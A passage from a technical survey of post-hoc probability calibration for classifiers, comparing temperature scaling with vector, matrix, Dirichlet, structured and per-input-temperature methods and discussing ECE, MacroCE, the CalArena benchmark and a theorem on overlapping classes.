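Patel and colleagues suggest that people who report ECE could choose the temperature that minimises it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes temperature scaling as a grid search for the lowest ECE on the validation set. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) also selects temperatures by ECE. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (2024) selects them by whichever metric it is reporting, ECE or NLL. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) calls ECE a "surprisingly overlooked" objective and finds that it works very well when the labelled data do not have to stay private.

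In the two-group example, the temperature with the lowest ECE is 0.69. It calibrates A perfectly but raises B's confidence from 0.995 to 0.9997, even though B is still right only 80% of the time. This barely changes B's ECE, because its confidence was already almost 1. The NLL, however, rises to 1.06, far above its value before scaling. This temperature would leave users worse off if they trust the model most when its confidence is highest.

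Finding the temperature that minimizes the ECE is also harder. The NLL has a single minimum, but the ECE in this example has two, at $T = 0.69$ and $T = 2.89$, with values of 0.10 and 0.20. Between them it peaks near $T = 1.99$, which by coincidence is almost where the NLL is lowest. A search that assumes a single minimum, such as the golden-section search in *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift*, could stop at the worse minimum. On real data, the ECE also jumps whenever a change in temperature moves a prediction from one bin to another, so searching a fine grid is safer.

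A more basic objection is that a very low ECE is easy to reach without better probabilities. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested a deliberately useless method that they call mean replacement. It measures the classifier's accuracy on the calibration set and assigns that number as the confidence of every prediction, with the remainder split equally among the other classes. They applied it to a vision transformer on ImageNet, with 10,000 images for calibration and 40,000 for testing. All values are multiplied by 100:

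| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 | 56.83 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 | 144.66 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so a paper that reports only those two numbers would rank it first. But its Brier score and NLL are both worse than with no correction. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, and recommend always reporting a proper score as well. In a less artificial case, *JUCAL* (2026) compares ways of calibrating several networks whose predictions are averaged. Calibrating each network before averaging came second overall but was among the worst methods by ECE.

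A single temperature can't imitate mean replacement, because it can't give the same confidence to inputs with different logits. Minimising the ECE over one parameter is therefore much less risky than minimising it over a flexible family of functions. But the ECE is a noisy target. For classifiers that rarely make mistakes, *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that fitting a temperature by NLL is about 20 times more data-efficient than estimating the ECE without assuming a particular form of miscalibration. This favours fitting with the NLL and using the ECE as a check. If the ECE rises clearly after scaling, different inputs probably need different corrections, and changing the objective would only move the error from one group to another.

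### Right answers, wrong answers and MacroCE

Some critics object to temperature scaling itself, whatever objective is used to fit the temperature. Joy and colleagues point out that a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including the correct ones, and they predict a separate temperature for each input instead. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, raise the same objection for question answering and propose a new measure to capture the problem.

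Their system retrieves passages from Wikipedia and extracts an answer from them. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it answered 33% correctly, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 27.1% to 4.0%. Si and colleagues chose the temperature by ECE instead of the usual NLL, because the list of candidate answers can contain several correct ones or none. The scaled confidences were less useful than the low ECE suggests. On another set of questions, for example, they all lay between 0.1 and 0.5 and were similar for right and wrong answers.

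Their measure, the macro-average calibration error or MacroCE, averages the shortfall in confidence on right answers with the confidence on wrong ones. If $\bar c_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average confidences on right and wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - \bar c_{\text{right}}) + \bar c_{\text{wrong}}\bigr] = \tfrac12\bigl[1 - (\bar c_{\text{right}} - \bar c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr].$$

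Temperature scaling barely changed MacroCE on Natural Questions, lowering it from 43.6% to 42.5%. ECE fell in all eight settings tested, while the change in MacroCE ranged from −1.1 to +2.5 points. The paper concludes that one temperature cannot improve calibration for right and wrong answers at the same time.

The second form of the formula shows that this is mostly a demand for better discrimination. MacroCE depends only on how far apart the two average confidences are. Lowering every confidence by 0.3 would leave it unchanged, although it would ruin the calibration of a calibrated model. Nor does perfect calibration bring it close to zero. For a calibrated model with accuracy $a$ whose confidences have variance $v$, it equals

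$$\tfrac12\Bigl[1 - \frac{v}{a(1-a)}\Bigr].$$

If groups A and B each had their own ideal temperature, every confidence would equal its group's accuracy, but MacroCE would fall only from 52% before correction to 49%.

MacroCE also rewards exaggerated confidence. Its expected value is lowest when the model assigns confidence 1 to every answer whose chance of being right is above the model's overall accuracy, and confidence 0 to every answer whose chance is below it. For example, if the model gets 35% of answers right overall, an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores best at a confidence of 1, not 0.4.

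Calibrating a model can also lower its confidence on correct answers. If it gives 0.995 to a group of identical-looking inputs and is right on 80% of them, its confidence on the correct ones has to fall too, because nothing in the outputs distinguishes them from the errors. Telling them apart takes new information, which Si and colleagues' method gets by checking whether versions of the model saved during training agreed on the answer. The method assigns a confidence of 1 if enough of them did and 0 otherwise. This lowered MacroCE to 31.7%, but ECE was 33.1%, against 4.7% for temperature scaling in the same comparison.

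They then asked people to judge whether the system's answers were right, with five people in each condition and 100 questions per person. On a score combining precision and recall, these judgments reached 0.48 with the raw confidences, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.58 with their method. So better discrimination and temperature scaling both helped users, although temperature scaling improves MacroCE little. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidences, which their measure discourages.

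*Safety-Flag* (2026) tests language models as content moderators, which decide whether to flag a text, and treats calibration separately from the ranking of decisions by confidence. The general-purpose models were very overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0, and one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. As always with two classes, scaling changed neither the decisions nor their order by confidence, so a human reviewer who checked the least confident decisions would have caught the same errors with or without it.

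### Hidden regions of miscalibration

The critics have a stronger case when the input can be used to predict that the confidence is wrong. Suppose a model gives confidence 0.8 to all its answers in two equally common subjects, and is right on 95% of them in history and 65% in law. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero and no temperature can lower it. Groups A and B had different confidences, so a reliability diagram would show both errors, but here the errors cancel and the diagram shows neither.

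*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a way to find such regions without knowing the subjects in advance. For each example, the method subtracts the confidence from the outcome, which is 1 or 0. It then trains a small network to place examples with similar differences close together, and averages the differences among neighbours. A clearly positive average marks a region of underconfidence, and a clearly negative one marks a region of overconfidence. A penalty stops the network from isolating single examples, whose differences are mostly chance. In a synthetic test with an overconfident, a calibrated and an underconfident cluster, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true calibration errors.

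They then applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks, three with multiple-choice questions and one in which the model predicts which of two responses a person preferred. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 6 percentage points. These regions contained 41% of the test examples on average. In several model families, the errors varied more between regions as the models grew. In other combinations, the model was overconfident by a similar amount almost everywhere, which a single temperature corrects well.

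Temperature scaling, fitted by NLL, improved these models' overall calibration but often worsened it on inputs where it had been good. Adjusting each confidence by the estimated local error improved calibration in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening it elsewhere.

The model in the history and law example is calibrated by the usual definition, so its entire loss under a proper score is refinement error, which correcting the outputs alone cannot reduce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could do better because their correction also uses the model's internal representation of the question. They trained it on 80% of each dataset, and the datasets had roughly 12,000 to 193,000 examples, far more than fitting a single temperature requires.

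## Variants with more parameters or a temperature for each input

A single temperature applies the same correction to every class and every input. Some variants correct each class separately, which can change the predicted class. Others let the correction depend on the input. Both kinds can remove errors that one temperature leaves in place, but they have more parameters to fit on the calibration set, and a poorly fitted correction can be worse than no correction.

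### Corrections that treat classes differently

Vector scaling fits a multiplier $a_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class, and matrix scaling fits a full matrix $W$ and a vector of constants $b$:

$$z'_k = a_k z_k + b_k \quad \text{(vector)} \qquad\qquad z' = Wz + b \quad \text{(matrix)}$$

The constants help when a model gives some class too much probability everywhere. In the earlier example with logits (4, 0, 0), every error fell on the second class. No temperature can give the second and third classes different probabilities, because their logits are equal, but adding a constant to one of those logits can. With the full matrix, the logit of one class can also shift the odds between two others. For example, a high cat logit can raise the probability of dog relative to toad, which is useful if most of the animals that the model mistakes for cats are dogs.

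The number of parameters rises quickly with the number of classes:

| Method | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix, Dirichlet and structured matrix scaling | K(K+1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Silva Filho and colleagues compare matrix scaling to adding another fully connected layer to the network, with the same risk of overfitting.

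All these methods can change the predicted class, so they can raise or lower accuracy. In the image experiments of the *CalArena* benchmark, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling raised accuracy by 0.62 percentage points on average, while plain matrix scaling lowered it by 4.39 points.

Vector scaling's class-specific multipliers can also treat two inputs differently when the uncorrected model gives them the same probabilities. For example, logits of (3, 1, 0) and (13, 11, 10) give the same probabilities, but multiplying the first logit by 1.1 gives confidences of 0.88 and 0.95. Fitting on log-probabilities avoids this, because they are identical for the two inputs. In Berta and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, vector scaling never improved on the uncorrected model when fitted on raw logits, but did much better when fitted on log-probabilities.

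Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues proposed in 2019, is matrix scaling applied to log-probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(W \log p + b)$. Its name comes from a derivation that models the classifier's probability vectors with Dirichlet distributions. In practice it differs from matrix scaling mainly by penalizing the constants $b$ and the off-diagonal entries of $W$, which link different classes.

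### How penalties control overfitting

The stored logits that Berta and colleagues used in *Structured Matrix Scaling* show why a penalty matters. The table gives the reduction in test NLL for four networks, and a negative number means the correction made it worse.

| Data, network | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Dirichlet | Structured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.149 | 0.150 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.155 |
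| CIFAR-10, LeNet-5 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.077 | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.602 | 0.598 | −35.361 | −0.400 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 0.134 | 0.266 | −8.204 | −0.166 | 0.273 |

Plain matrix scaling is safe and sometimes useful with ten classes, but it fails badly with a hundred. An NLL increase of 35 means that the corrected model gives almost zero probability to the true class of many test images. This probably happens because the matrix overfits the calibration set, as networks overfit their training data.

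Dirichlet calibration limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Berta and colleagues point out that its penalty on the off-diagonal weights gets weaker as the number of those weights grows, although a larger group of weights is easier to overfit. Their own method, structured matrix scaling, reverses this. It has two steps:

1. Fit a single temperature and divide the logits by it. This gives overconfident and underconfident models logits of similar size. Without this step, the same penalty would restrict some models much more than others, because small logits need larger weights to produce the same effect.
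2. Fit a matrix correction to the rescaled logits $z$, written as a departure from leaving them alone: $\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((I + \mathrm{diag}(v) + M)\,z + b\bigr)$. The vector $v$ adjusts each class's own multiplier, $M$ holds the off-diagonal weights, and $b$ holds the constants.

The second fit minimises the NLL plus a separate penalty on each group of parameters. In the simplest setting, with $n$ calibration examples, the objective is

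$$\mathrm{NLL} + \frac{K}{n}\lVert b\rVert^2 + \frac{K}{n}\lVert v\rVert^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\lVert M\rVert^2.$$

Each penalty's weight is the number of parameters in its group divided by the number of examples. With 5,000 examples, the weight on $M$ is 0.018 for ten classes and 1.98 for a hundred, so with a hundred classes the off-diagonal entries stay close to zero unless the data strongly support larger values. If all three groups are zero, the result is ordinary temperature scaling. Dropping $M$ gives structured vector scaling, which has 2K parameters.

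Berta and colleagues tested these methods on 65 tabular datasets with seven models each. A single temperature lowered the average test NLL by 0.015. Without penalties, vector scaling lowered it by only 0.005 and matrix scaling raised it by 0.064. With the structured penalties, vector scaling lowered it by 0.017 and matrix scaling by 0.021, both more than a single temperature. Dirichlet calibration lowered it by 0.009, but the comparison is a little unfair because the method's designers recommend choosing the penalty for each dataset by cross-validation. Berta and colleagues used one fixed value because the method was already about 70 times slower to fit than theirs.

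### Corrections that keep the predicted class

Because temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a prediction, a more flexible method with the same guarantee has to be nonlinear. Ensemble temperature scaling is the smallest step in that direction. It mixes the tempered probabilities, the original ones and a uniform distribution:

$$p'_k = w_1\, p_k(T) + w_2\, p_k + \frac{w_3}{K}$$

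The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so with the temperature there are three free parameters. The first two parts rank the classes in the same order and the third adds the same amount to each, so the ranking doesn't change. For the photograph of the cat, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with $T = 2$ give probabilities of 0.664, 0.206 and 0.130. The uniform part also keeps every probability at or above $w_3/K$, so the log loss on any one example is at most $\ln(K/w_3)$, or 3.4 here. Berta and colleagues' smoothing also mixes in a uniform part, but with a fixed weight, whereas ensemble temperature scaling fits the weight to the data.

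Order-preserving functions are a much larger family, which can change the logits in any way that keeps the ranking of the classes the same. Rahimi and colleagues proposed neural networks with this property in 2020. When the logits are sorted, temperature scaling multiplies every gap between neighbours by $1/T$, whereas an order-preserving function can replace each gap with any other positive gap. For example, the logits 3, 1 and 0 have gaps of 2 and 1, which $T = 2$ turns into 1 and 0.5. An order-preserving function could turn them into 1 and 0.9, giving probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. This lowers the odds of cat against dog as much as the temperature does, but leaves the odds of dog against toad almost unchanged.

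Arad and Rosset (2025), in *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, fit a simpler member of this family. They pass every class's probability through the same non-decreasing function $g$ and rescale:

$$p'_k = \frac{g(p_k)}{\sum_j g(p_j)}$$

Choosing $g(p) = p^{1/T}$ gives temperature scaling. Arad and Rosset instead let $g$ be any step function that never decreases, and choose the steps by minimising the NLL. The rescaling makes the problem non-convex, so they start from a standard monotone fit and improve it by random search. In tests on 75 classifiers across seven image and text datasets, this method had the best average rank by NLL on five datasets and ranked first for every ImageNet model. It took about 15 minutes to fit on the larger datasets, compared with seconds for a temperature.

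A shared function of this kind still can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. For example, the two groups from the previous section have logits (2, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) and accuracies of 90% and 80%. Calibrating the first group requires $g(0.787)$ to be 18 times $g(0.107)$, because the true frequencies are 0.90 and 0.05. The second group has a higher top probability and lower other probabilities, so a non-decreasing $g$ must give a ratio of at least 18 there too, but the correct ratio is 8. Any method that calibrates both groups has to use the whole prediction when it corrects each class.

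Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, observe that temperature scaling raises the uncertainty of predictions in a particular way, which they call homogenization. They search for the best correction within a larger class of functions that share this property, and report better calibration than with a single temperature and better detection of inputs unlike the training data.

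Independent evidence on the more flexible order-preserving methods is limited. Berta and colleagues left Rahimi's and Qian's methods out of the CalArena benchmark because both were too slow to run on all of it.

### A temperature for each input

An adaptive temperature is computed by a function separately for each input. Predictions stay the same because all of an input's logits are divided by the same positive number. To calibrate both groups above, the function only has to compute each group's ideal temperature from the logit gap.

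The methods differ mainly in what they compute the temperature from. Parameterized temperature scaling, by Tomani and colleagues, computes it from the logits with a small neural network. Balanya and colleagues compute it from the entropy of the prediction. Both methods use only the classifier's outputs, so neither could correct the model that gave a confidence of 0.8 to every answer in history and in law.

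Joy and colleagues compute each input's temperature from the feature vector that the classifier produces just before the logits. They compress these features with a variational autoencoder, a network that reduces data to a few numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. The autoencoder learns one normal distribution over the compressed features for each class. A small network then turns the log-likelihoods of an input's compressed features under the K distributions into a temperature. An image far from the centre of every class tends to get a higher temperature than a typical one.

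The autoencoder and the small network train together on held-out data, in under a minute for most datasets. The classifier gets nearly all the training images right, so on those the small network would learn to return a low temperature for every input. Held-out data also contain wrong predictions, which need a high temperature, so the network learns a compromise for each region of the feature space based on how often the classifier is wrong there. On CIFAR-10 it typically gave animals higher temperatures than vehicles. When Joy and colleagues interpolated between the average features of a car and those of a bird, the temperature rose in between.

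The table gives their average ECE, in percent, for networks trained with the NLL. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images.

| Data, network | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3.75 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 7.54 | 6.28 | 5.18 |
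| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 4.51 |

The adaptive temperature has the lower ECE in every row, but some of the gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the averages differ by 0.28 points, while the standard deviations are 0.43 for one temperature and 0.60 for the adaptive one. The gain for the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet is more convincing. These comparisons use the ECE and no proper score, so they can't show how much the full probability vectors improved.

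There is some evidence that adaptive temperatures help in deciding which predictions to reject. Joy and colleagues rejected the least confident predictions first and computed a summary score for the accuracy of the rest, where higher is better. For the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the score was 79.8 without scaling, 79.6 with one temperature and 81.3 with an adaptive one. A single temperature has little effect on how inputs rank by confidence, whereas a temperature based on features can move unusual inputs lower in the ranking. On CIFAR-100, the gains were only about 0.1 points.

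Results on text are more modest. In *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022) studied systems that retrieve documents and then use them to answer a question or check a claim. They used one temperature for the retrieval scores and another for the scores of the model that reads the documents. They compared fixed values for these temperatures with values that a small network predicted from each example's scores.

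| Task | ECE before | Fixed temperatures | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating an answer | 55.1% | 3.75% | 3.56% |
| Extracting an answer | 37.1% | 2.94% | 2.38% |
| Checking a claim | 7.02% | 1.15% | 1.30% |

Predicting a temperature for each input helped slightly on two tasks and hurt slightly on the third. Calibrating both stages together had a much larger effect. When Dhuliawala and colleagues calibrated only the model that generates the answer, the ECE stayed at 47.3% with a fixed temperature and 45.2% with a predicted one. Their method can only lower confidence, because the network's output passes through a logistic function to give $1/T$, which always lies between 0 and 1. That suits these overconfident systems, but correcting underconfidence on a group of inputs would require a different formula.

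*Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (2020) applies the same idea to models that classify every pixel of an image, using a temperature that varies with the image and the pixel's position.

### The CalArena benchmark

Most comparisons so far involve a few networks, and the designers of one method usually chose the settings for the others. CalArena, published by Berta and colleagues in 2026, is the largest attempt to compare post-hoc methods on equal terms. They describe it as nearly 2,000 experiments, though the ones they list total 1,791. Each experiment pairs a dataset with a trained model. Every method receives the model's predicted probabilities on a calibration set and is scored on its corrected probabilities for a test set.

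| Benchmark | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tabular models, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| Advanced tabular models, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| Images, two classes | 9 | 3 | 13 |
| Classical tabular models, several classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| Advanced tabular models, several classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |
| Images, several classes | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 8 |

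The measure is the Post-Hoc Improvement, which is the test loss before correction minus the test loss after it:

$$\Phi = \mathrm{loss}(\text{before}) - \mathrm{loss}(\text{after})$$

The loss is a proper score, so it penalizes a correction that discards information, which the ECE would miss. Berta and colleagues mainly use the Brier score because the NLL can be infinite. For each experiment, they compute a method's win rate, which is the share of competing methods it beats, and then average the win rates within each benchmark. The uncorrected model is one of the competing methods.

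Structured matrix scaling ranked first overall on multiclass problems, followed by structured vector scaling and plain vector scaling. On images, structured matrix scaling had a win rate close to 0.95, compared with below 0.2 for the uncorrected model. On the classical tabular models, its win rate was close to 0.7, compared with below 0.5 for the uncorrected model.

Win rates don't show the size of the gains, so the next table gives the average improvement in the Brier score, multiplied by 100. The last method in the table fits a smooth curve to each class separately, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

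| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | too slow |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | too slow |
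| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | too slow |
| Smooth curve for each class | 0.52 | 0.03 | 4.39 | not included |

By this average, temperature scaling came 11th of 20 on the classical tabular models, 10th on the advanced ones, 8th on images and third of ten on ImageNet. On images it still achieved 79% of the best method's improvement, or 93% when measured by NLL, and it reduced ECE by 8.6 points against 8.9. Structured matrix scaling wins almost every comparison on images, but it adds very little for someone who needs only the confidence of the top class.

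Plain matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration had only slightly higher average win rates than temperature scaling on the three smaller multiclass benchmarks. They look worse in the table, which also accounts for how badly a method fails. Dirichlet calibration gave almost no improvement on images, and matrix scaling made the Brier score worse by 0.10.

On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling had a win rate of almost 1.0, ahead of structured vector scaling and ordinary temperature scaling. This is odd because it reduced NLL by only 0.026, while a single temperature reduced it by 0.040. A single temperature is the special case with $w_1 = 1$, and three parameters can hardly overfit, so ensemble temperature scaling should do at least as well on NLL, the loss the benchmark uses to fit it. Perhaps the solver did not find the best weights.

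The advanced tabular models hardly improved with any method. The largest gain was 0.03, and the gains from seven methods were between 0.00 and 0.03. These models were already well calibrated, so there was little left to correct.

With two classes, most of the improvement over temperature scaling came from one extra parameter, a constant added to the scaled logit. It raised the average gain on the advanced tabular models from 0.14 to 0.25. Unlike a temperature, the constant can move the point at which the prediction switches from one class to the other. Adding a squared term as well gives quadratic scaling, which is the exact correction for two normal distributions with unequal variances and ranked first overall for two classes.

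There are reasons to discount the ranking somewhat. Berta and colleagues designed both structured matrix scaling and the benchmark, and they had tuned the method's default penalties on 33 of the 65 datasets in the classical tabular benchmark. That could favour the method in that benchmark, though not on images, where it won most clearly. The image benchmark has only 20 experiments, some using the same kinds of networks as in 2017. Every method also ran with fixed settings, which probably hurts Dirichlet calibration most. CalArena gives methods only the predicted probabilities, so it can't test temperatures based on features, such as those of Joy and colleagues.

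### When the extra parameters pay

Extra parameters help when they remove more error than fitting them adds. Fitting $p$ parameters on $n$ examples adds an estimated $p/(2n)$ to expected NLL. For ten classes and 5,000 examples, that is about 0.011 for a matrix and 0.002 for vector scaling. The ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 had at most a little to gain from extra parameters. Compared with one temperature, the structured matrix lowered NLL by 0.006, while the plain matrix, which incurred the full fitting error, raised it by 0.003. LeNet-5 had much more to gain, and even the plain matrix lowered NLL by 0.054 compared with one temperature.

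Arad and Rosset's experiments show how the balance shifts with the number of classes. The table gives average ranks by NLL among eight options, where 1 is best, and lists the datasets from fewest classes to most. R52 contains news articles in 52 classes, and Food-101 contains photographs of 101 dishes.

| Dataset | One temperature | Vector | Matrix | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
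| CIFAR-10 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| 20 News | 3.3 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| R52 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Food-101 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Matrix scaling was the best method for 77% of the models on Yelp, a dataset with very many examples per class. On datasets with 52 or more classes, it was on average no better than no calibration. A single temperature ranked ahead of matrix scaling on every dataset with 20 or more classes.

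Even among families with very few parameters, the best choice depends on the size of the calibration set. On two-class data, Berta and colleagues found that one, two and three parameters did about equally well when the set was small, and that the three-parameter quadratic correction did better than the others as the set grew. Penalties that depend on $K$ and $n$ adjust for this automatically, which is why the structured methods lose so little when there are too few data to fit their parameters well. At a thousand classes, however, structured vector scaling, with 2,000 parameters, gained only 0.33 in CalArena, against 0.32 for one temperature.

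## Classes that overlap

Most of the images behind the results so far clearly belong to one class, but in other problems an input can belong to more than one. For example, a blurred scan may fit two diagnoses equally well. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration*, prove that when classes overlap, one temperature can leave a large calibration error, even if the user chooses it with full knowledge of the true probabilities. They also report experiments in which temperature scaling does very badly, but judging by their numbers, the solver probably never reached the right temperature.

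### The theorem

In the simplest version of the theorem, the inputs lie on a line and the K classes come in pairs. Inputs from class 1 are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and inputs from class 2 from 0.2 to 1.2. Each following pair repeats this pattern a distance K further along, so classes overlap only within a pair. An input at 0.5 belongs to class 1 or class 2 with probability 1/2 each.

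The theorem makes two assumptions about the trained model:

- **Large margins.** At every training point, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than $\ln K$, and the other logits differ from one another by no more than a constant.
- **Little change nearby.** Around a fixed share of the training points in the overlap, the logit of the labelled class stays almost the same within a small distance.

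The proof then runs as follows:

1. About half of the training points in the overlap have the label 1. Near such a point, the model is confident in class 1 and gives class 2 about the same low logit as the classes from distant pairs.
2. A new input near that point nevertheless belongs to class 2 half of the time.
3. No temperature can give class 2 a probability much above $1/K$ there. At $T = 1$ class 1 is already more than K times as probable as class 2, and lowering the temperature widens the ratio. Raising it lifts class 2, but it lifts the other K−2 classes almost equally.
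4. Whenever class 2 occurs, the loss is therefore at least about $\ln K$. The distance in the second assumption may shrink as the training set grows, but the number of points grows in proportion, so these neighbourhoods always cover a fixed share of the overlap.

The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's is then at least a constant times $(1-\alpha-1/K)\ln K$, where $\alpha$ is the share of each interval outside the overlap, here 0.2. The general version allows inputs of any dimension, but requires classes of similar size, many of which overlap with a few others, and inputs that don't bunch up in small parts of the overlap.

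Suppose, for example, that the model gives each input a logit of $m$ for the class of the nearest training point and 0 for every other class. Of the inputs it assigns to class 1, 60% belong to class 1 and 40% to class 2. The best temperature gives class 1 a probability of 0.6 and divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the other classes. With ten classes, class 2 gets a probability of 0.044 when it should get 0.4. The table shows how far the resulting NLL exceeds the lowest possible value, 0.555.

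| Classes | Best temperature | Uniform guess | Remaining 0.4 all given to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 4.05 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.88 | 6.35 | 0.12 |

Chidambaram and Ge describe the scaled model as asymptotically no better than random, meaning that its error grows in proportion to $\ln K$, like that of a uniform guess. In the example, its error grows 0.4 times as fast, so the scaled model is still much better than guessing.

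In this example, the model's confidence after scaling is 0.6 and its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is zero. Its only error is in how it divides the remaining probability among the other classes. As the last column shows, post-hoc calibration could remove most of this error if it learned which classes are partners. Matrix scaling can do this, but it needs far more calibration data when there are many classes.

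### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

To test how far a network's confidence extends around its training points, Chidambaram and Ge trained five architectures on 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For every training image, they measured the distance to the nearest image of another class and sampled random points at up to half that distance. The average probability the networks assigned to the original class stayed close to 1 for the first 20 to 30% of the distance. The same happened on CIFAR-10 when they replaced all the labels with random ones.

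This only partly supports the second assumption, because the sampled points are training images plus random noise. A real photograph from another class would usually be further away. The nearest image of another class was at least about 10 away, and the experiment tested only the first half of that distance.

The requirement that all the wrong classes have similar logits probably fails more easily. Chidambaram and Ge found wrong-class logits near zero on the training images. But if a network gave dog a clearly higher logit than toad on new photographs of cats, raising the temperature would move more probability to dog than to toad, and the error would be smaller than in the theorem.

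### How Mixup escapes the bound

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of training examples. It draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, forms the input $\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j$, and trains on the loss

$$-\lambda \log p_{y_i} - (1-\lambda)\log p_{y_j}.$$

For example, a blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

When classes overlap, training on blended examples stops the model from being certain around each training point. Many blends fall at any point in the overlap, some mostly from class 1 and others mostly from class 2. The prediction with the lowest loss there is a weighted average of their labels, so both classes get a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of classes K grows. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence from the true probabilities then stays below a constant, regardless of K and the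 amount of overlap.

That constant need not be small, so the result does not show that Mixup-trained models are well calibrated. The proof also covers only blends of points that are close together, whereas ordinary Mixup blends random pairs. It uses a variant that Chidambaram and Ge call d-Mixup, which blends $d+1$ points at a time in $d$ dimensions.

### The experiments

Chidambaram and Ge first tested the idea on two classes of random inputs with 300 coordinates. Both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, and the mean of the second class is shifted by a fixed amount in every coordinate. They trained a ResNeXt-50, an image network, on 4,000 points, setting 10% aside for calibration, and averaged five runs. They applied temperature scaling only to the ordinary network, not to the Mixup networks.

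| Shift | Best possible accuracy | NLL, ordinary + scaling | NLL, Mixup | NLL, 4-Mixup | ECE, ordinary + scaling | ECE, 4-Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.5% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 4.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.05 | 66.7% | 3.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 40.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.01 | 53.5% | 4.30 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 46.9% | 10.2% |

They then created overlap in image data by pairing classes at random and giving 0%, 25% or 50% of each class's training images the label of its partner class. At 50%, an image's label gives no information about which class of the pair it came from. The table shows the NLL on test images.

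| Data | Noise | Ordinary, unscaled | Ordinary + scaling | Mixup, unscaled | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
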